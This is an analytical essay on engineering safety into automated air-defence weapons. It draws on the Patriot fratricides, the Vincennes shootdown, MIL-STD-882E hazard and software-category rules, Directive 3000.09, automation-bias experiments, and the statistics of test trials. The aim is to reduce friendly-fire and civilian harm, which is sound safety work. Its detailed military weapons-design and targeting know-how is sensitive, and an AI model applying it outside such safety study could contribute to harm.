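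An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. In practice this took the batteries out of the war, because a ballistic missile would often arrive before anyone could get permission.

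Friendly losses in that war were rare relative to the number of sorties, but Hawley counted two fratricides among Patriot's 11 engagements, or nearly one in five.

### Which explanation fits the Patriot

Ding's theory fits the Tornado case well. Testers found the fault years before it killed anyone, but the development process had no easy way to act on their findings. Exercises had also shown that Patriot was poor at identifying friendly aircraft, and a Pentagon task force was "puzzled" that this never led to a robust fix.

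The loss of the F/A-18 is harder to explain this way. Ding concedes that it fits the theory of normal accidents best, since radar interference, a week-old workaround and an ambiguous order combined in a way nobody had planned. But only the false track was hard to predict. Anyone who had written down what "ready" did to a battery in automatic mode would have seen the danger.

Hawley, Ding's main witness on the Patriot, accepts all three explanations. Hawley blames the "irreversible waterfall" of military purchasing, calls such accidents normal in Perrow's sense, and says Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations.

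The timing is another reason not to give the first requirements too much weight. They made the shootdowns possible by putting a dangerous mode in the weapon, but in 1984 the Army knew enough to tell crews not to use it. The shootdowns became likely after 1991, when the Army itself decided to rely on that mode with less training.

Ding studies three cases of accidents and one success, but does not compare them with the many weapons that contractors built by the same method and that never shot down a friendly aircraft. The success is a flight-planning tool from Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops its programs in short cycles with their users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the team fixed an outage within 12 hours. That is encouraging, but a planning tool is not a weapon, and Ding accepts that working without a detailed specification may be wrong for systems such as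 nuclear command and control.

Hawley says that human-factors specialists give better advice once a prototype exists, but their advice would matter most before then. A weapon programme can reduce this problem by having real crews try rough mock-ups before it signs the main contract. The contract can then specify the losses that must not happen and leave the screens and some of the division of work open to change.

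### Finding the hazard on paper

The main American rulebook for this work is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage. Analysts must look for hazards in the hardware, the software and the points where people use them.

One way to search is to start from control actions, the commands that people and software give. Leveson developed a full method of this kind, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. A short version has four steps:

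1. Name the loss to be prevented.
2. List the control actions that could cause it.
3. Work out what would make each action unsafe. Someone may fail to give a command when it is needed, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, or leave it in force too long.
4. Add a barrier, and check whether the barrier creates a hazard of its own.

For the Patriot, one loss is that a battery destroys a friendly aircraft. The analyst also needs to count an enemy missile hitting whatever the battery is defending as a loss, because otherwise the safest battery would be one that never fires. The control actions include choosing the mode, labelling a track, moving the launchers between standby and ready, and stopping an interceptor in flight. The order to bring launchers to ready is the example in the table.

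| What goes wrong with the order | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A real missile is approaching | The missile gets through |
| **An officer gives it in the wrong circumstances** | **The battery is in automatic mode and already holds a false track** | **The battery fires, and the interceptor may find an aircraft** |
| An officer gives it too late | The missile has passed the last useful intercept | The missile gets through |
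| It stays in force too long | The raid is over and friendly aircraft are returning | The next false track draws an immediate shot |

The second row describes what happened to the F/A-18. An analyst could write that row without knowing anything about radar interference, as long as they knew that a track can be false.

The analyst would then ask why a sensible officer might give the order. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The order came from headquarters, but the mode was set at the batteries, and "ready" sounds like preparation. Worse, the standby setting was itself a barrier that commanders had added within days, and removing it fired the weapon.

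### Choosing a barrier

The Department of Defense ranks barriers by how well they work. Applied to the launcher order, its ranking looks like this, with the most effective first:

- **Eliminate the hazard by design.** Returning a launcher to ready never releases a shot at a track that the computer already holds. Someone has to release that track separately.
- **Change the design to reduce the risk.** A ballistic missile track counts as a target only if a different type of radar confirms it, so fewer false tracks become targets.
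- **Add a safety device.** The order to go to ready also switches the battery to semi-automatic mode, until an operator selects automatic again.
- **Add a warning.** Before the order takes effect, the headquarters display shows that one target will be engaged at once.
- **Rely on procedures and training.** The officer says "launchers to ready, hold fire", and the crew reads back the mode.

For a hazard that could kill someone, the standard advises against relying only on procedures and training. The 1984 guidance against automatic mode was that kind of protection, and it was abandoned in the first war in which the mode looked useful. A physical lock would have been stronger, but it would also have left crews unable to engage Scuds in 1991 until someone removed it. An analyst therefore has to consider both the deaths that automatic mode could cause and the missiles that crews could fail to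 stop without it.

The barriers on the list have drawbacks too. If the order switches the battery to semi-automatic mode and a real missile arrives, an operator has to notice and act within the time budget. That is reasonable with 57 seconds, but with seven the missile may hit whatever the battery was protecting. A second radar may be out of range or under repair. The analyst therefore has to repeat the four steps for each barrier.

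Analysts also rate each hazard by severity and probability. A single death or a loss of $10 million puts a hazard in the top severity category, "catastrophic". Losing a Tornado jet with two people aboard therefore gets the same severity rating as losing an airliner with 290, so anyone choosing between two barriers should also consider how many people are at risk.

The combined rating runs from low to high, and a catastrophic hazard rates at least medium unless the designers eliminate it. Doctrine, training and warnings do not count as elimination under the standard. An instruction not to use a mode can lower the estimated risk, but the hazard must remain on record.

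### How much checking the software needs

Engineers can use the records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will stick. New software has no such record, and its faults do not come from wear. MIL-STD-882E therefore rates a software function by how much control it has and how bad a failure could be. The table lists the five software control categories and the checking each requires if a failure could kill someone.

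| Category | What stands between the software and an accident | Required checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nobody and nothing can detect the failure and step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent person or device has time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | The same as category 1 |
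| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, or the software informs a critical decision, and there are several independent safeguards | As above, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | The software informs decisions, but no action is needed to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | The software has no part in safety | None |

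The amount of checking software needs depends as much on how severe a failure could be as on how much control the software has. If the worst result of a failure were an injury that kept someone off work for a few days, even autonomous software would need only the checking in the fourth row.

If a programme skips the required checking for its most critical software, the manager must record a high risk, then either pay for the work or ask a more senior authority to accept the risk formally. A representative of the weapon's users must agree before anyone accepts it.

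Assigning the category is the weak point. In *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) searched the official handbooks and found almost no guidance on how to do it. They propose that analysts presume every safety function to be autonomous and move it to a less demanding category only if its design fits that category's description. Software that serves several functions takes the most demanding category among them. The paper's worked example is a car's braking system, so it does not show that two analysts would assign the same category to a weapon's function. The presumption is still a good one, because anyone who wants less checking has to justify it.

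The rule on shared software would also have mattered for the Patriot. If both modes use the same code, engineers have to check it to the standard for automatic mode, even when the guidance forbids crews to use that mode.

The standard does not seem to have a newer edition. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a revision F was under development, but an amendment called Change 1 came out instead in September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the amendment followed from a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for safety reviews to consider features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch. The changes Hales lists are mild. They define civilian harm and add it to the examples of requirements that a programme should identify, but they do not require an abort feature or change the software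 categories.

DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They said a revision F would follow only if the group recommended it and a senior council approved. In June 2026, a commercial catalogue still listed as the current edition the text with Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

### Moving identification from advice to action

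The categories show what happens when designers change who identifies a doubtful aircraft. Suppose software on the notional warship gathers the clues and suggests a label, and an operator decides whether to declare the aircraft hostile.

Software that advises on whether to shoot at an aircraft belongs in category 3 at best, and only if there are independent safeguards against bad advice. The contractor then has to analyse the design as well as the requirements and architecture. The contractor might call the software "influential", category 4, because it only gives advice, but that category covers information that the standard calls "safety-related", a term it reserves for accidents that cause minor harm.

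Now suppose the navy lets the software declare aircraft and missiles hostile by itself, and the ship fires unless an operator objects. The operator needs 15 seconds to step in. The slower missile leaves 57 seconds, which puts the software in category 2, and the faster one leaves 7, which puts it in category 1. In both cases the contractor must also analyse the code. The operator's veto does not reduce the work, which is sensible because an operator who can stop a shot may still fail to do so.

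The navy might instead automate only identification and keep an officer to authorise each shot. Since a person completes the command, this design would fall into category 3 if the officer is an independent safeguard. Tran and colleagues call controllers independent when they use different sources of data, decide and act separately, and fail separately. An officer who sees only the software's "hostile" label does not meet the first condition and, as in the earlier example, is likely to miss most false alarms caused by bad data.

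The software in that arrangement belongs in category 1 or 2, even though a person still presses the button. Hawley reached much the same view from experience, writing that an automated system with "an inadequately trained crew is a de facto fully automated system". A programme that automates identification should therefore reassess every later step, including the unchanged ones.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands of a design

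The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons refers designers to MIL-STD-882E and adds requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The weapons must work as expected against enemies who adapt, and they must resist tampering and cyberattack. The relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the technology and the data behind it. Operators must get clear feedback on the system's status, which for the tactical director in 2003 would have meant seeing the batteries' mode beside the launcher control.

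Before formal development of most new kinds of autonomous weapon begins, senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets. A designer can meet this requirement partly through the plan, for instance by keeping the weapon out of airspace that airliners use.

The demand on time and area limits an autonomous weapon most directly. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended to stop or get input from an operator. This demand is written as a goal, which someone must turn into a requirement that an engineer can test.

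Suppose a captain lets the ship's software fire without approval from 14:00 to 16:00, and the directive requires each engagement to be completed by 16:00. The interceptor takes 2 seconds to launch and 10 more to reach its target, so the last firing command must come by 15:59:48. If the software gave the command at 15:59:50, the intercept would happen two seconds after the permission ended. A programmer given only the words "active until 16:00" would probably have applied the limit to the launch.

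After 3:59:48 the software must hold fire or ask, and an operator may have 7 seconds to answer. It would be better to require a warning to the captain at 3:45, while there is time to decide calmly whether to renew the permission.

The requirement also has to cover what happens when nobody answers. The directive allows the system only to stop or seek further input, so it can't treat silence as permission. This is easy to accept for a drone searching for a missile launcher behind enemy lines. If jamming cuts the drone off from its operator, it abandons the attack and misses one target. On the ship, stopping may let a missile through, so designers have more reason to give the operator a reliable way to answer, such as a dedicated switch instead of a menu.

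The ship's crew will need to stop some engagements after launch, such as when an airliner strays into the area. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. To give the crew the same ability, the designers have to build a receiver and a way of ending the flight into the interceptor, and choose where the debris may fall. The first set of requirements has to cover all of this, because refitting a magazine full of finished missiles would be very expensive.

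## Designing the operator's displays and controls

If an interceptor is heading for the wrong aircraft, the crew must notice within seconds to abort it in flight. Whether they notice depends largely on what the designers put on the screen.

To veto a classification meaningfully, the operator needs to see the evidence behind it as well as the label. "Hostile" gives only the software's conclusion, while "no IFF reply, climbing through 7,000 feet, inside an airway" gives the operator facts to check that conclusion against. The operator also needs to know when a sensor is degraded, because a missing IFF reply means little if the receiver is faulty. The operator must have enough time to make a judgement (15 seconds on the notional warship), not just to press a button. Each control should do one known thing, unlike the Patriot order to make launchers ready, which also released a missile.

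### What the *Vincennes* displays showed

The cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, carried Aegis, a highly automated system for tracking aircraft and controlling weapons. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately for its whole flight. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) recounts how the crew nevertheless came to believe that the airliner was a fighter descending towards them.

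The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route led towards the ship. A few minutes later one of the ship's two guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

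Rogers and the senior officers relied on four large screens, which showed each track's position, course and speed, and a short label that the crew could type in. The screens could not show altitude as it changed, which appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next.

One large screen also showed the airway as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. The airliner was three or four miles from the centre, so it appeared off the line even though it was well inside the corridor. Rogers took this as evidence that it was not an airliner, because the airliners the crew had seen before usually kept to the centre.

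The label came from a mistake with the IFF equipment. An operator selected the airliner's track just after take-off, but this did not make the IFF "range gate", the area from which the equipment accepted replies, follow the aircraft. The gate stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and the equipment picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, in atmospheric conditions that carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis never linked the code to the airliner, but the operator announced an F-14, and someone typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. Nobody looking at the screen could see that the label was based on a brief reading from a separate device.

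In the last half-minute before Rogers fired, a crew member repeatedly reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing, and the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft had given its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. One officer noticed the climb and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The officer advising Rogers on air threats did not check the console, which showed the correct altitude, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

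### Why the crew reported a descent

Medical experts who advised the investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The investigators also thought the crew member might have confused two numbers on the readout and reported the range, which was falling, as the altitude.

*Machine Failing* recounts another explanation, from Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. The *Vincennes* had first numbered the airliner 4474, but a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had entered it as 4131. Aegis automatically adopted the frigate's number and matched 4474 to an American aircraft coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone who then asked for 4474 would have seen an aircraft that really was descending.

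The investigators' timeline gives some support to the idea that someone looked up the airliner under its old track number, 4474. An operator called up that number for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although Aegis recorded no more than about 385. But the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet, higher than the airliner was at the time, and its number left the system 40 seconds later. Someone would have had to look twice in those 40 seconds to see it descend. The investigators rejected the idea of a mix-up on the data link between the ships because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out someone using the old number.

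Under any of these explanations, an arrow on the large screen showing that the aircraft was climbing would have given the officers a chance to catch the mistake. If Dotterway is right, an alert that the track number had changed would have too.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast altitude was changing, but he was unsuccessful. He recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. The investigators were right that Aegis "functioned as designed", but the design was part of the problem.

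Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have settled the decision, given the other signs of an attack. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal. The investigators recommended no discipline but wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe also wanted the vital data separated from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

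### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite the *Vincennes* as an example, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew ignored the identification. However, Crowe wrote in 1988 that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and that people still had to do so. The crew overlooked altitude data, but Aegis never gave them an identification to reject.

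In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how 9,000 adults responded to advice, with 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

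In most rounds, people gave an answer, received advice said to come from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. The sample included few experts, though, since only 25 of the 9,000 people correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

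*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also about 22 on average and had attended university. In the easier rounds, people could check the answer from the picture. Across all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the civilians.

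Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but this is probably not a good measure of aversion. They counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice, and the number of rounds they counted roughly equals the total number of easy rounds with an algorithm. The figure therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the algorithm agreed.

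The cadets' military and AI training may explain why they followed bad advice less often, but nobody assigned that training at random. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets still followed bad advice less often after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the results suggested training could work, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

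Participants in these experiments also had to answer before seeing any advice. Operators whose screens show the software's label first might follow it more often than these participants did.

### Missing what the machine does not report

The experiments could not measure errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. Designers need a different remedy for these errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, the officer reviewed only the 20 or so that the software flagged, so he or she could not find a hostile track the software missed. Reviewing the other 980 at 15 seconds each would take about four hours. The screen could instead show the few tracks that fell just below the software's threshold, or a second sensor with separate software could raise its own alarms.

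People are also poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 percent of them in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. Better automation can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

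In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who automate a job because people are unreliable still expect a person to take over when the machine fails. Because the machine does the routine work, the person gets less practice but still has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is hardest.

In 2009, ice made the speed readings on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off. As Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount, a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening, and they stalled the aircraft, which crashed. A warning that the speed readings were unreliable, placed above the other alerts, might have helped them more than another alarm.

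One way to keep operators in practice is to leave them some of the easy work. An operator who has identified ordinary aircraft all morning will know the traffic when a doubtful aircraft appears. The US Navy does something like this with Aegis. Several sailors help identify tracks, and they can do so by hand even when the software could do it. Manual identification takes a larger crew and can't keep up with a big raid.

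### Consent or veto

Aegis and Patriot can both be set to wait for an operator's consent to each shot, or to fire unless an operator vetoes it, perhaps during a countdown. The choice matters more when operators often fail to answer in time.

Suppose the software on the notional warship raises 9.9 true alarms and 9.9 false ones, as before. An independent officer judges 90 percent of each kind correctly but answers only 80 percent of all alarms in time.

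| Design | Hostile tracks engaged, of 10 | Harmless tracks engaged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Veto | 9.1 | 2.8 |

Changing from consent to a veto means also attacking tracks whose alarms nobody answered, which here adds two hostile tracks and two harmless ones. On a quiet patrol with one hostile track in 1,000, the same change would add two harmless tracks but only 0.2 hostile ones. A veto therefore makes more sense during a raid, when most alarms are real, or when the harmless tracks are unlikely to be aircraft with people aboard. The captain should be able to switch between consent and veto as conditions change, and the screen should always show which is active.

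Operators can also come to give consent out of habit. Writing in Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It often stopped with an unclear error message, and operators had to press P to continue. They did this so often that they pressed it even when the fault was real. The machine had six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. Dickerson concludes that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure rather than a safeguard.

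An officer who has other evidence can catch many false alarms even if the only control is an approval button. But the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows that every unnecessary request for approval makes the next approval less meaningful. A designer can stop asking for consent to harmless actions, such as pointing a radar, and can require the officer to approve each serious action in a different way. To approve a missile launch, for example, the officer might have to select the track on the screen before the button works.

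### Showing confidence

A display can also show how confident the software is. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent otherwise. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think this suggests that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets could not have known this, and in real life it would be sensible to prefer a tested system. The result shows that operators may act on a statement of confidence even when the statement is wrong.

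An accuracy figure on the screen can easily mislead the officer. If software classifies 99 percent of tracks correctly, a designer might put "99 percent" beside every track it flags as hostile, although on a quiet patrol, when very few tracks are hostile, most of those flags would be false. The officer needs the chance that this particular track is hostile. Calculating that requires an estimate of the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile, which may be little better than a guess, so the screen should also show the evidence for the flag.

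### Forcing an independent check

A designer can require the officer to record a judgement before the software's label appears, or to consult a second source before firing. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that designs prompting people to verify the output themselves were the most effective against automation bias. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

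The *Vincennes* had a second source available in the *Sides*, which was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. The captain of the *Sides* had judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and some of the crew thought it was an airliner. Nothing in the investigators' timeline suggests that Rogers heard either opinion. A rule that another ship must confirm a fighter's identity before anyone fires might have brought these opinions to his attention, if the radio circuits were free.

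The main drawback of such a check is the time it takes. If it adds 5 seconds to each judgement, an officer facing the slower missiles can judge only two tracks in time instead of three. The designer could require the check for aircraft but not for objects flying like missiles. This would not help when the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as it did with the Tornado jet.

### Controls between manual and automatic

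Patriot's automatic mode gave crews few ways to influence an engagement. Aegis crews have more intermediate settings, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. One rule automatically sends IFF queries within a chosen area, another labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile, and a third removes presumed clutter, such as weather, from the screen. Crews can turn on any combination of these rules, and they separately choose whether the system only points out threats or also fires at them.

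This lets a crew automate routine work and make the doubtful decisions itself. But three on-off rules have eight combinations, and an operator who has just come on watch may not know which combination is active. The clutter rule can also cause an error of omission, because an operator can't question a track that has disappeared from the screen. Operators should have a quick way to bring removed tracks back.

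Designers can also limit what the crew or software may do. Airbus airliners have hard limits that stop pilots from giving certain dangerous commands. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots but let them override. On a warship, a hard limit might block any shot at an aircraft in an airway. Such a limit would have protected Flight 655, but airways covered more than half of the Persian Gulf, and Crowe thought an attacker might choose to fly in one. A soft limit that requires a second officer to confirm the shot would be safer for the ship, although two officers who rely on the same false label may both approve it.

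### Has the operator's role become a formality?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation in air defence have made human control meaningless in some situations. As machines took over more tasks, operators went from controlling the system to passively supervising it. Armed forces came to accept this as normal, mostly without debating whether they should.

Bode and Watts want international law to set minimum conditions for human control. Operators would have to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's decisions. They should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts regard strict training as necessary but "not a panacea", because people have a limited ability to supervise a fast and complex system.

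Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita are more optimistic, calling automation bias a "tractable" problem that better design, training and procedures can reduce, though not eliminate. The *Vincennes* incident partly supports their view, since a few changes to the display would have made the crew's most serious errors easier to notice.

The evidence on both sides is limited. Bode and Watts examined four systems because the systems had been involved in accidents, so those cases cannot show how often operators exercise real control when nothing goes wrong. The West Point experiment took a typical cadet 12 minutes, which is too short for vigilance to fall much, and nobody was under attack.

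Better displays and training cannot increase the time an operator has to decide, so they will help more with aircraft of uncertain identity, when the operator often has minutes, than with fast missiles.

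## Testing the machine and its crew

A good display may help operators catch the software's mistakes, but only a test can show how many they catch. Testers have to estimate how often the software and crew together would attack something harmless, and find the conditions in which that estimate no longer holds.

### From components to ordinary crews

Testers usually work from the parts to the whole. On the notional warship, they would start with component tests, feeding recorded radar data to the identification software and comparing its labels with the known answers. They would then connect the software to a simulated radar and launcher and simulate raids that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. In live trials, real aircraft and target drones would approach the ship, and the crew would fire only at the drones. These are all developmental tests, which engineers use to find faults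 while they can still fix them.

In operational testing, sailors like those who will serve on the ship use the finished system in realistic conditions, against people playing a clever enemy. An operator who has just come on watch may not know, as the engineer who wrote the software does, that it sometimes swaps labels when two tracks cross.

When the software changes, testers have to repeat some of this work.

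### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires developmental and operational testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Department of Defense buys them. The department wants the tests to include adaptive enemies, repeated cyber testing and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI component with new data.

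The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no failure rate or number of trials. It makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds. A single threshold is unlikely to suit both a decoy launcher and a missile, so each programme needs its own. It should be set before testing starts, or managers will be tempted to choose one that the weapon has already met.

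The most detailed rules for testing AI are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual that took effect that December. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set that the developers never see, so that nobody can fit the software to the test, even by accident. This set must cover unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs.

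The manual also requires testers to assess how well users can predict the system's actions, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the test methods are not mature. This gap is serious because, according to reports cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, US forces used Claude, a generative model, within the Maven targeting system during the war with Iran.

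The Department of Defense then produced two guidebooks on developmental testing. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and the department completed one on autonomous systems in September (Department of Defense, 2025).

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the navy wants to show that the ship's software would attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless aircraft. In each trial, one harmless aircraft approaches, and the trial is clean if the software does not attack it.

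If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the highest rate at which such a run would still have a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

If software completes a number of test trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by that number. After 100 clean trials, the software might still attack 3 percent of harmless aircraft. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. The Patriot would have needed a rate below 1 in 41,000 sorties in 2003, which would take about 123,000 clean trials to show.

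If the software fails once, the navy needs about 4,700 trials in total to show the same thing. Even software that attacks 1 in 3,000 harmless aircraft, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

Some of these trials are cheap because testing whether the software would attack an airliner doesn't require firing a missile. The ship could sail near a busy air route with its launchers disconnected and record what the software would have done. At 100 aircraft a day, it would complete the 3,000 trials in a month.

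However, the formula assumes that the trials are independent and typical of operational use. Thirty passes by the same daily flight in clear weather provide much less evidence than thirty independent trials. A month of testing on airliners would also reveal little about how the software treats a damaged friendly jet returning through a raid with a dead transponder.

### Counting on the crew

A human check greatly reduces the number of trials. If the crew independently stops nine in ten of the software's mistaken attacks, the software can be wrong ten times as often:

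1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Showing that the software attacks fewer than 1 in 100 harmless aircraft takes about 300 clean trials instead of 3,000.

In 300 clean trials the software makes no mistakes, so the crew has none to catch, and the trials cannot show whether it would stop nine in ten. Testers have to plant errors, for example by having a simulator label a friendly aircraft hostile, and count how many the crew stops. If the crew stops all of 29 planted errors, or all but one of 46, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. With 29 planted errors, the two sets of trials still total only about 330.

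The testers' choice of errors can determine the result. Crews will do well if every false label contradicts a correct altitude on the same screen. But in the earlier example, an officer who shared the software's bad data stopped only 26 percent of false alarms. With that officer, the software could be allowed to mistake no more than about 1 in 740 harmless aircraft for threats. Showing that it met this limit would take 2,200 trials without an error, so most of the saving in trials would be lost.

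The planted errors should therefore include swapped tracks and faulty IFF receivers, and the crews must not know which tracks are false. Since nobody knows exactly how common each fault will be in service, testers should report a separate catch rate for each. They should also use several crews, because one excellent crew could stop all 29.

### Joint Activity Testing

The crew needs to be tested with the software, although testing them without it would be simpler. An experiment with nurses shows why it is unsafe to assume that the crew's skill without the software predicts how often they will catch its mistakes.

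In Joint Activity Testing, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University give people cases on which an AI tool does well, moderately or badly, and compare how people perform with and without the tool. Woods, with Dekker, also criticised dividing work by substitution.

The three describe their largest study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient. They worked in four conditions: without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. They scored well if they were more concerned about the patients with emergencies than about the others.

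Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100 percent means that participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means that they were more worried about the other cases than about the emergencies. If they rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases without AI, the best result would widen that gap to 5 points, and the worst would put emergencies 0.6 points below the others.

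The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that the nurses found easy on their own, but its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those same cases. Tests therefore have to include crews working with the software when it is wrong, because testers cannot tell from a crew's unaided skill how many of the software's errors the crew will stop.

The AI notes barely changed the effect of the predictions. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the red bar showing the prediction "swept everything else away". This casts some doubt on the advice to show operators the evidence behind a label, and it strengthens the case for withholding the label until they have made their own judgement.

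*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them.

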